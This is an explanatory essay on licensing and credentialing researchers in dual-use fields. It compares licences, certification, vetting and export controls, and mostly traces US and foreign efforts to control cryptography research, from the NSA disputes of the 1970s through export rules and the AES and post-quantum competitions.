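# Licensing and credentialing of researchers in dual-use fields, including frontier AI

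## Licences, certificates and vetting: what the terms mean

In the United States, surgeons need a state licence to operate, but mathematicians who design ciphers and engineers who design large AI models do not need a licence. The Supreme Court upheld a state's power to require a licence of every physician in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), and the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) still cites the case in support of medical licensing. Mittelstadt observed in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development is not a formal profession, and that software engineering, its closest relative, has historically lacked both licensing schemes and a well-defined standard of care.

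The contrast matters most for dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for protection or benefit but also for serious harm. A new way of breaking ciphers lets a bank find a weakness in its own system, but also lets a thief exploit it. Work on how a virus spreads can help people who make vaccines and people who want a weapon. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same difficulty because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who want to exploit them. "Dual use" also has a narrower legal meaning in US export law, where a dual-use item is one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or mass-destruction ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013). That definition classifies items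 and doesn't help decide who should work on them.

### The instruments

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, and the authority can withdraw it. A surgeon's licence is the standard example. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) added the practical test of whether someone who practises without a licence risks a fine or a jail sentence.

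In certification, a body attests that a person has passed its test, but people without the certificate may still do the work. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Registration only requires people who want to do the work to put their names on an official list, and nobody can refuse them. Friedman's example is the taxi driver whose number is displayed in the cab so that a passenger who is robbed can give it to the police.

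Official names are a poor guide to which of these a person holds. The National Governors Association distinguishes them by whether the law protects the title, the work, or both. A "certified nurse aide" in a federally regulated nursing home is not allowed to do the job without the certificate, so the certificate is really a licence. Elsewhere, the same document gives nursing assistants as an example of voluntary certification, which suggests that the terms are hard to apply consistently, even for people trying to define them. One person can also hold several credentials. Most American physicians have a state licence, which lets them practise, and a certificate from a specialty board, which employers value.

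Personnel vetting is a check on a person's identity, record, contacts and loyalties. A government that investigates a physicist's background before she sees classified weapons data is vetting her, but the investigation does not assess her ability as a physicist. Legislatures have sometimes attached a crude form of vetting to an ordinary licence. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn on a 1952 Texas statute that made every applicant for a pharmacist's licence swear that he was not a Communist, and on a similar rule for veterinarians in the state of Washington. Friedman found the link between such oaths and professional skill far-fetched, and for pharmacists it plainly was. Loyalty is more relevant to public safety when someone handles a dangerous pathogen. Even then, an oath is a weak test of loyalty, because a person who means harm will be willing to lie.

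An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a particular destination. A manufacturer might apply for one to ship an infrared camera to a buyer in China. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's own country. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an American who shares an infrared camera's technology with a Chinese national in the United States, and who may need the same permission as if he had sent it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* lists exemptions for fundamental research, defined as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for US citizens and permanent residents.

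Licences also differ in who holds them. An individual licence belongs to a named person, and revoking it stops only that person. A company licence belongs to an organisation and covers its activities, sites or products. The definition in Svorny's *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* allows for both, since it covers "individuals or entities" that meet the state's criteria. In American nuclear power, the company needs a licence for the reactor, and each operator at the controls needs an individual one.

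For large technical projects, it is hard to choose between licensing individuals and licensing companies. Mittelstadt points out that AI systems often come from big teams drawn from several disciplines and countries, that no single person may fully understand the result, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one team member. A board that disciplines individuals would therefore often struggle to identify the person responsible. Licensing companies avoids that problem but misses researchers who work alone, who can do important work in cryptography and computer security with just a laptop.

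### Three questions a gate can answer

These instruments address three separate questions: whether a person is competent, whether that person is trustworthy, and whether the activity is allowed at all. People who call for "licensing" in a dual-use field often have only one of these questions in mind, and no instrument deals fully with all three.

| Instrument | Is this person competent? | Is this person trustworthy? | Is this activity allowed at all? |
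|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | No, though it tells the police whom to look for | No |
| Certification | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Individual licence | Yes | Sometimes, through added conditions | Assumes so, and limits who may do it |
| Personnel vetting | No | Yes | No |
| Export licence | No | Partly, as to the recipient | Yes, for one item and destination |
| Deemed-export licence | No | Only through nationality | Yes, for one technology and recipient |
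| Company licence | For the organisation, not each employee | Depends on the conditions | Yes, for a site, activity or product |

The deemed-export rule restricts who may see sensitive technology, based on nationality and residence. It is the easiest to misread, because it looks like a check on trust. The rule may apply to a reliable foreign student, but it doesn't apply to any citizen, even a disloyal one.

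The surgeon's licence has a different gap, since it certifies a person for surgery in general but doesn't settle whether a given operation should happen. In research, that question is often the whole dispute. Everyone may agree that a virologist is skilled and honest and still disagree about whether she should do a particular experiment. Prepublication review is one way to address such disputes directly. A researcher submits a paper to an authority before publishing it, and the reviewer rules on the paper and need not judge its author.

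Fields without licences still have informal gates. An informal gate is anything, other than a legal or official requirement, that determines who can take part or be believed, such as hiring, reputation or access to equipment. Akerlof (1970) remarked in *The Market for "Lemons"* that diplomas, doctorates and "even the Nobel Prize" serve to some degree as certification. A cryptographer with no licence may still need a doctorate to get a post and a record of published work before anyone trusts her cipher.

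### Why license anyone

Economists usually give two reasons for licensing an occupation. One is that customers cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. In Akerlof's example of used cars, a buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars keep them rather than sell at that price, so the average quality drops, the price falls again, and more owners withdraw. In his model, dishonest selling shrinks the market to nothing, even though some buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car. He lists guarantees, brand names, chain restaurants, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that limit this process.

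Leland (1979) examined licensing as a remedy and found that a minimum standard, which shuts out the worst sellers, raises welfare in a number of cases but is not generally the best possible solution. The economist Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is a general one where customers cannot judge quality, but in his model a minimum standard may or may not help. A market full of low-quality sellers is therefore not enough by itself to justify a licence.

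The other reason is harm to third parties. Friedman, who disliked licensing more than most, accepted this as the main argument that a believer in free markets has to take seriously. He imagines an incompetent physician whose bad treatment sets off an epidemic. If only the patient suffers, Friedman regards it as a matter between patient and physician. But an epidemic also harms people who never chose the doctor. He concedes that to prevent such outbreaks, everyone, including the patient and the physician, might conceivably accept a rule that only competent people practise medicine.

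The case for licensing dual-use research rests mainly on this second reason. If a pathogen escapes or an attacker turns a powerful model on a hospital's computers, most of those who suffer are strangers to the research. Akerlof's argument applies less often, because much research has no customer in the ordinary sense. Mittelstadt notes that AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first, and the same is true of much cryptography and virology. Mostly other specialists read technical papers, and they can probably judge them about as well as a licensing board could. There are exceptions. Akerlof's argument applies in full to a company that hires someone to test its network for weaknesses, since it may be unable to tell a good tester from a bad one.

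Friedman's epidemic does not quite fit dual-use research, because his physician does harm through incompetence. A virologist can also do harm that way, by carelessly letting a virus escape, and a competence test might have kept her out of the laboratory. But she can also release a virus on purpose. Skill then makes her more dangerous and helps her pass the examination, so only vetting has a chance of stopping her. She can also do careful, honest work and publish it, and a stranger can use it to do harm. No check on the virologist would prevent that. An authority would have to restrict the experiment or its publication, which would also keep the result from people who need it for protection.

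Licensing may not suit dual-use research. Nebraska's review programme, which the National Governors Association quotes, considers licensing most appropriate under four conditions: the public could suffer enough harm, practitioners work independently and are hard to supervise, the law can define the work clearly, and the work does not consist mainly of things that anyone may ordinarily do. Some dual-use research clearly meets the first condition, but the other three are less certain. An academic cryptographer works independently, but an engineer at a large AI company has managers and colleagues who can watch what she does. The boundary between AI research and ordinary programming is hard to define. Cryptography is largely mathematics, which anyone may do.

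### Friedman's objection

Friedman's main complaint was that licences end up protecting the people who already hold them. Barbers think about the rules of barbering every working day, while their customers get a haircut only now and then and have little interest in lobbying the legislature. So the pressure for a licence comes from the trade. Plumbers also fill the board that grants plumbing licences, since only a plumber can tell who is a competent plumber. Gellhorn, whom Friedman quotes, reported that 75 per cent of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. Applicants whom the board rejects find other work and lose interest in changing the rules, so members of the trade keep control of who may join it.

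Leland, who was friendlier to minimum standards, similarly concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Morris Kleiner's research on ordinary occupations gives this worry some support. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *Occupational Regulation & Licensing*, he found that licensing does little for overall quality and raises the wages of licence holders. Cox and Foster, who reviewed the costs and benefits for the Federal Trade Commission, were also sceptical of most licensing proposals, but they declined to conclude that the costs always exceed the benefits and recommended judging each proposal separately.

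Friedman preferred certification where he thought any control was necessary. Customers can see who has passed the test, but everyone else remains free to compete, so the public can go to someone without a certificate if the certified charge too much. This helps customers who cannot judge competence themselves, but it does little about an epidemic caused by a bad doctor, because a bystander gains nothing from knowing that someone else's doctor lacked a certificate. Certification is therefore a weaker alternative for dual-use research than for barbers. Friedman's worry about who controls entry to the field may well be stronger, though, because few people are qualified to judge work on a frontier model, and many of them are likely to work for companies that would gain if a licence kept competitors out.

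How these considerations balance depends on the field and on what its gatekeepers actually do. Five questions allow a comparison between fields as unlike as cryptography and virology:

- Who got in, and who stayed out? An informal gate can exclude as many people as a legal one.
- Who judged competence? It may have been a state board, a private examiner, an employer or other researchers, and in some fields nobody did so formally.
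- What did anyone check about trust? A criminal record, a nationality and a stated purpose are very different things to check.
- What did the authorities enforce? A rule that no one applies may still frighten careful people away from lawful work, while the reckless ignore it.
- What did it cost? The bill can include money and delay, research that nobody did, and competitors who never got started.

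## How governments tried to control cryptography researchers

Cryptography is the design of codes that keep messages private or prove who sent them. Until the 1970s, it belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. A small commercial market existed, but the government kept the most advanced techniques secret for military, diplomatic and intelligence use, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

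University researchers ended that near-monopoly. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an associate professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key cryptography. This lets a person publish the key for encrypting messages to her while keeping the decrypting key private, so strangers can write to her securely without first exchanging a secret. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified NSA history and the memories of people on both sides, reports that the NSA regarded the technique as classified even though it accepted that the two men had used no classified material.

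Wallerstein (1982) set out the NSA's worries for a National Academies panel in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not easily break, or might learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. Published work might also help someone break American codes, which stay in service for decades. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some of its machines dated from soon after the Second World War. But American businesses were starting to move money and records by computer, and they needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage. Wallerstein conceded that too much secrecy about cryptography could therefore also harm national security.

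Cryptography researchers did not need a licence to work, so officials who wanted to restrain them had to use laws and powers meant for arms exports, patents and research grants.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. The society was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would present more work. Meyer warned that the society and its authors might face prosecution under federal laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He gave only his home address, but two reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

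Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter. He denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. This was little help to the researchers, who had to decide what to do in the summer of 1977, before anyone had established whether Meyer was acting for the NSA.

Meyer's best legal argument rested on export law. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which implemented the Act, covered technical data as well as equipment. On a broad reading, which followed the logic of the deemed-export rule, a professor who explained a cipher at a meeting with foreigners in the audience might be exporting arms without a licence. The National Research Council confirms that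 the government applied the restriction on technical data to research at open meetings inside the United States.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Hellman explained that he had tried to stay out of the NSA's way by asking its staff which areas of research to avoid, but they had refused to tell him. Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research on cryptography, and a prosecution under the export law might fail on free-speech grounds. But he could not rule out a prosecution. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz told him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

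Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had papers on the programme and would normally have presented them themselves. Schwartz advised them not to speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a doctoral student more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman speak for them. They stood on the stage at Cornell on 10 October 1977 while he presented their work, and the government took no action.

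The letter did not keep these papers from the public, and the press coverage probably brought them more readers. But the letter did stop two students from speaking one afternoon, because the threat was most serious for people without tenure or an employer's lawyers.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent law gave the government more control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, they can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep it secret. In 1980, a Justice Department official told Congress that some inventions are in effect too dangerous to disclose as patents normally require. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) later quoted this testimony.

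The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains that the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order when an agency asked for one, and could not lift it until the agency agreed. The office could do little more than point out that someone had already published the invention. A request rested on the agency's opinion, and defence agencies had delegated the authority to form that opinion to officials far below the agency's head.

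The Invention Secrecy Act mattered because the government could otherwise classify very little private research. Under President Carter's 1978 order on classified information, officials could not classify the results of non-government research that used no classified material, unless the government acquired a property interest in them. The order did not change the Act. As the committee observed, an inventor outside the defence world therefore had to either publish and give up ownership of the idea, or apply for a patent and risk losing the right to discuss it.

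In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents. If he did, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not say why it had issued the order, when it would end or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October.

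Publicity seems to have freed both inventions from secrecy, but most inventors received none. The board that handled secrecy orders for the armed services had requested over 41,000 of them in 40 years, and from the late 1950s to the late 1970s the number in force stayed between about 4,100 and 5,100. Only a small share concerned ciphers. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, listed seven orders on cryptography as of February 1980 and more than 250 before 1978. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Congress had promised inventors compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had denied ten of them outright.

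### Who pays for the research

Most academic cryptographers wanted to publish rather than patent, so patent secrecy orders did not affect their work. But they needed funding, and much of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research in their field. In 1975 an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such exclusive authority.

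Two representatives of the National Security Agency (NSA) visited the National Science Foundation (NSF) in May 1977 to discuss coordination. An NSF official agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for review, but said the foundation would ignore any advice against funding that came without reasons. The agreement let the NSA see planned research early but did not give it a veto.

Reviewing grant applications turned out to be a poor filter. The NSA had reviewed and approved an application from Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, who then used the money to help develop RSA, the public-key system he devised with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman in 1977. According to the NSA's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, Rivest had worded his proposal so generally that the agency did not notice the threat. It may have been impossible to notice, because researchers seldom know exactly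 what they will discover when they apply for a grant. When *Scientific American* described RSA that August, the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

The agency objected more firmly in the summer of 1980. Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security. He suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. The story reached the front page of *The New York Times* on 27 August. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau compared the moment with physicists' loss of freedom at Los Alamos and biologists' loss of freedom under the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA.

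People close to the affair disagree about how far it was a power struggle between the two agencies. The National Research Council reports that a decision at White House level eventually left both free to fund cryptography. The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the condition that he notify it immediately of any result that might need classification and let it review such results before he published them. If the foundation chose to review a result, he had to wait up to sixty days for a decision. If the government classified the work, he had to help officials collect his notes and papers.

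MIT thought these terms conflicted with its own policy on cryptographic research. It also thought they were unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated milder wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, about a year after the NSA's objection. In April 1982 President Reagan issued a new order on classified information. Wallerstein reads the order as making the grantee the first to judge whether a result is sensitive. This is hard to judge for someone without a security clearance, who doesn't know which codes the government uses or which foreign codes it can read.

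The NSA also started its own programme of unclassified grants, which made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year. According to the agency's internal history, Inman secured a commitment from the Office of Naval Research, another funder of academic science, to coordinate its grants with the NSA. It is difficult to tell how much research this discouraged, because funders often do not have to explain rejections and nobody counts the proposals that researchers decide not to write.

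### The voluntary review scheme

While these disputes went on, Inman looked for a more general answer. He was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since as far as he knew the only buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask them, and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computer systems, a problem the NSA had barely considered. An internal panel gave him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or persuade companies and universities to cooperate voluntarily. He seems to have tried Congress first, with a bill modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history.

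The government was left with persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, to the agency before publication. They rejected this, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work, so the NSA could not show them its evidence. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

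The group's report, dated February 1981, recommended a trial of prepublication review that would work as follows:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly with any request for changes, cuts or a delay, and explains the request as far as it can.
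4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The director of the NSA appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. They are free to ignore the request, and an author need not submit the paper in the first place.

The appeal committee was a real concession, because the NSA's appointees would be in the minority. But it had no power over the author either. An appeal could only show the researcher and the agency whether people outside the NSA shared its concern.

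Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the proposal, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also thought that a voluntary scheme could become the first step to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

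By 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers, a respectable number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA decided that two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The count is a poor measure of how dangerous the literature was, because authors who distrusted the NSA could choose not to submit their papers, and those may have been the papers it most wanted to see.

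The NSA was not fully satisfied. It feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that would slip through and do serious damage. Even a scheme that worked well on 45 ordinary papers could miss one like that, and the agency expected the danger to grow as more people entered the field. It also disliked the simultaneous submission, because by the time the NSA read a paper, the journal's referees might have it too, and they had made no commitments to the agency.

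### How long it lasted

Something close to this happened in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption in software. Xerox submitted it to the government while seeking an export licence for a program, and company officials said the NSA had told them it preferred that they not publish. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that one of the colleagues whom Merkle had asked for comments passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the restriction. Gilmore sent it over a network to more than 8,000 sites around the world. He faced no criminal charges. Merkle wrote to the sites to say that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

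Accounts differ on why Xerox held the paper back. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it, and a Xerox vice-president insisted that the company had acted for business reasons. Gilmore had heard that Xerox was worried about its dealings with the NSA. If he was right, the review was less voluntary for a company that sold to the government than for a professor.

The NSA told Markoff in 1989 that it approved about 93 per cent of the papers that companies and universities submitted. In 1996 the National Research Council wrote that the agency had made only a few requests for changes since the scheme began, and that academic research appeared to have suffered no lasting harm. Davida, however, told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". Both views may be partly right, because a count of requested changes leaves out researchers who avoided the subject from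 the start.

Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect. Inman recalled much later that researchers had used it for about a decade, and that it then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Because the scheme was voluntary, it may have remained formally in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

The NSA's review of cryptography papers worked as well as it did because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a handful of agency readers could get through everything they wrote. The NSA was also unusually well qualified to review the papers. It made and broke codes itself, so it could judge whether a result threatened its work without hiring outside experts. It seldom objected, so cooperating was little burden for most researchers. Wallerstein warned that other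 sciences lacked these features, and that officials would find it much harder to judge the effect of any single paper in them. By the 1990s, cryptography was also becoming a larger field.

Inman later judged that the NSA had lost less intelligence than it had predicted because foreign users adopted the new methods slowly. He attributed this to lack of demand, not to the review scheme. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have cared more about how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect companies' secrets, and he mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. This is one man's hindsight, but it carries some weight because he had tried to get a law against the research. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted following his ego in the heat of the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right.

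### The licence that stayed on a list

The idea of licensing cryptographers did come up in Washington. Walling and his co-authors, of the research institute SRI International, consulted more than 60 experts and listed every way the government could in theory regulate encryption research. The list includes licences for individuals or organisations that do such research, security clearances for researchers, a ban on some or all foreign nationals, a rule confining the work to secure federal sites, and tracking the movements of known experts.

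Walling and colleagues recommended none of these. They advised the government to encourage open research, keep export controls away from scientific talks and papers, and rarely, if ever, use secrecy orders on cryptography. Their main reason was that businesses and civilian agencies were coming to depend on electronic systems and would need their own cryptographers to find weaknesses in those systems. They thought that if the Defense Department controlled the field, private companies would not develop that skill, and customers would suspect any product the department approved.

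They also saw no clear, objective way to decide when work was close enough to cryptography to justify restricting it. For example, one item on their own list is a proposal to license people in "certain branches of mathematics or computer science", because cryptographers use tools from number theory, statistics and the study of hard computations. Licensing only people who call themselves cryptographers would miss a mathematician whose theorem breaks a cipher, but a licence broad enough to include her would cover thousands of people with no interest in codes.

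The experts interviewed all agreed that the NSA should keep fully up to date with new cryptographic technology, but they disagreed about whether it should control any of it. Voluntary review let the agency follow the field without giving it the power to stop it, which may help explain why the study group and the NSA could both accept it for a time.

### Export licences for products

The government was much stricter with products. An American company could make and sell strong encryption at home without permission, but usually needed a licence to sell it abroad. The State Department controlled items on the Munitions List under ITAR, and the Commerce Department controlled ordinary dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations. In 1996 most systems with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, unless the State Department chose to transfer a product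 to Commerce.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the American government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, has a 56-bit key, which takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to search for as a 40-bit key. Because the threshold for stricter export controls was 40 bits, the government applied them to a cipher that it recommended to American banks.

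In *The NSA Papers*, Abernathy (1992) published the NSA's written answers to his questions about these controls. The agency said it judged each application on the type of equipment, its proposed use and the user, and that it approved over 90 per cent of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it. Products that only proved a user's identity or controlled access to a computer went through the Commerce Department without NSA review. The NSA also said it knew of no American firm that export law had prevented from making and using encryption equipment within the country.

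The approval rate probably understates how strict the system was. Walling and colleagues noted in 1981 that the NSA helped manufacturers alter products so that they could be exported. If a company weakened its cipher and then got a licence, that would count as an approval. A company that expected a refusal might never apply, or might sell a single weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. The software industry found the process so slow and unpredictable that it complained to the President's National Security Advisor, who directed the NSA to negotiate with the industry.

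The two sides also disagreed about the effect on business. Davida complained in 1989 that the United States led the world in cryptographic research but had no products. Three years later, the NSA told Abernathy that the country led the world in making and exporting information security technology. Both had reason to exaggerate, but foreign competition was real and had been for some time. Walling and colleagues cited a count of about three dozen vendors of cryptographic terminals worldwide, ten of them foreign. Four of those ten had their headquarters outside NATO, beyond the reach of the allies' joint export controls. An American restriction could send customers to these firms without preventing them from getting encryption.

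In the 1990s the government also tried to use export rules to influence how companies designed their products. In 1993 the White House proposed a standard for encrypted telephones, built around the Clipper chip, that would let law enforcement recover a stored copy of the key. Nearly all the written comments opposed it, but the government adopted it in February 1994, though only as a voluntary standard. In 1995 officials drafted rules that would let companies export stronger encryption software, with keys of up to 64 bits, and get a faster export review if they built in a similar recovery feature.

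President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. By then Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, two academics who wanted to publish encryption software, had challenged the export rules in court.

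### Countries that licensed the work itself

China and Russia went further than the United States by requiring permission to develop encryption. In October 1999, China's State Council issued a regulation that treated commercial encryption technology as a state secret. The state encryption authority designated the organisations that could research and manufacture it, and sellers needed a licence. American companies that year needed permission only to export encryption.

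China later loosened this system, shifting the main control over commercial cryptography from the people who develop it to the more sensitive products and their uses. Its Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, separates commercial cryptography from the kinds that protect state secrets, and encourages research on the commercial kind. Testing and certification are voluntary for most commercial products, but compulsory for some that affect national security or the public interest. In 2023, the State Council replaced the 1999 regulation with one that follows the law.

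Russia still licenses developers. Under Decree 313 of April 2012, a company or sole trader needs a licence from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's domestic security agency, to develop, produce or distribute encryption tools, or to maintain them for others. Engineers employed by a company do not need licences of their own, but for the company to qualify, its staff must have a degree or retraining in information security and a minimum period of experience. A skilled engineer with no formal training, who could publish freely in the United States, would not help a Russian firm qualify.

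## How cryptographers judged competence without a licence

American cryptographers never had an examining board, but they mostly agreed on whose ciphers deserved trust. A designer publishes a cipher in full, and anyone can try to break it. If capable people try for years and fail, other cryptographers come to trust the cipher and think better of its designer. A successful attack discredits the cipher and builds the attacker's reputation.

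This way of working depends on a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published in an 1883 essay on military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing harm. Only the key has to stay secret. An army can change its keys overnight, but it cannot quickly replace a system that thousands of soldiers have learned to use. Kerckhoffs's principle also makes public testing possible, since a designer who follows it can publish the system without revealing anything that must stay secret.

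### Break first, design later

Failed attacks on a cipher are good evidence that it is secure only if the attackers were skilled. Bruce Schneier, who ran a small cryptography consultancy, explained this in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998) to amateur cipher designers, who were sending him about two new ciphers a week. His main point was that anyone can create a cipher that they can't break themselves. An inventor's failure to break their own cipher therefore means little unless they have already broken other people's.

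Schneier told beginners to start by breaking ciphers that others had already broken, without looking up the solution. They should then break something new, publish the attack, and only after that begin to design ciphers. He reported that most conferences rejected designs from unknown people but accepted their attacks on existing ciphers. Newcomers could therefore enter the field without a degree or a well-known supervisor, though they still needed the mathematics and a lot of free time.

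Experts still screened ciphers informally, because they could not examine everything. According to Schneier, they looked at ciphers that were designed by respected colleagues, used in large public systems such as mobile phones, or published in the academic literature. They ignored designs that strangers posted to internet newsgroups.

Government competitions made it a little easier for outsiders to get experts to examine their ciphers. In 1998 cryptographers were examining 15 candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a new cipher for US government data. One candidate, FROG, came from a small company in Costa Rica, and its designer only realised how unconventional it was when he heard the other entrants speak. FROG's place in the competition gave experts a reason to study it, and they soon published weaknesses. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, eventually won the competition.

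### Outsiders check an official cipher

The AES replaced DES, which had been the government's standard cipher since 1977 and was developed less openly. IBM designed DES in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it for comment in 1975. Diffie and Hellman objected that its 56-bit key was too short. In 1977 they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. DES has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, so the machine could try them all in about 20 hours. They put its cost at roughly $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford.

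The Bureau doubted that anyone could build such a machine soon and kept the key at 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. That ended the argument about whether 56 bits were enough, but it does not confirm the 1977 estimate, because chips had improved enormously by then.

Critics also distrusted the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace each group of six bits with four others. The designers would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from the differences in the results. DES resisted this attack much better than similar ciphers with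 other tables did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had known about the technique by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, but had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

The outsiders were right about the key length, which they could check with arithmetic. They had to guess at the designers' reasons for the S-boxes, and they seem to have guessed wrong. Because those reasons were secret, sound engineering looked like possible sabotage for almost twenty years.

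### The post-quantum competition

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key systems in common use. The timeline in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* records that the agency asked in December 2016 for replacements that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers. NIST had received 82 schemes by November 2017 and accepted the 69 that met its minimum requirements. Each team had to supply a full specification and working code, which the agency put online for anyone to attack.

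In January 2019, NIST moved 26 schemes to a second round. Seventeen were for encryption or for agreeing on a secret key, and nine were for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff et al., 2019) lists a signature scheme called Rainbow and a key-agreement scheme called SIKE among the 26. Both were among the 15 schemes in the third round, which began in July 2020, and Rainbow was one of the seven finalists.

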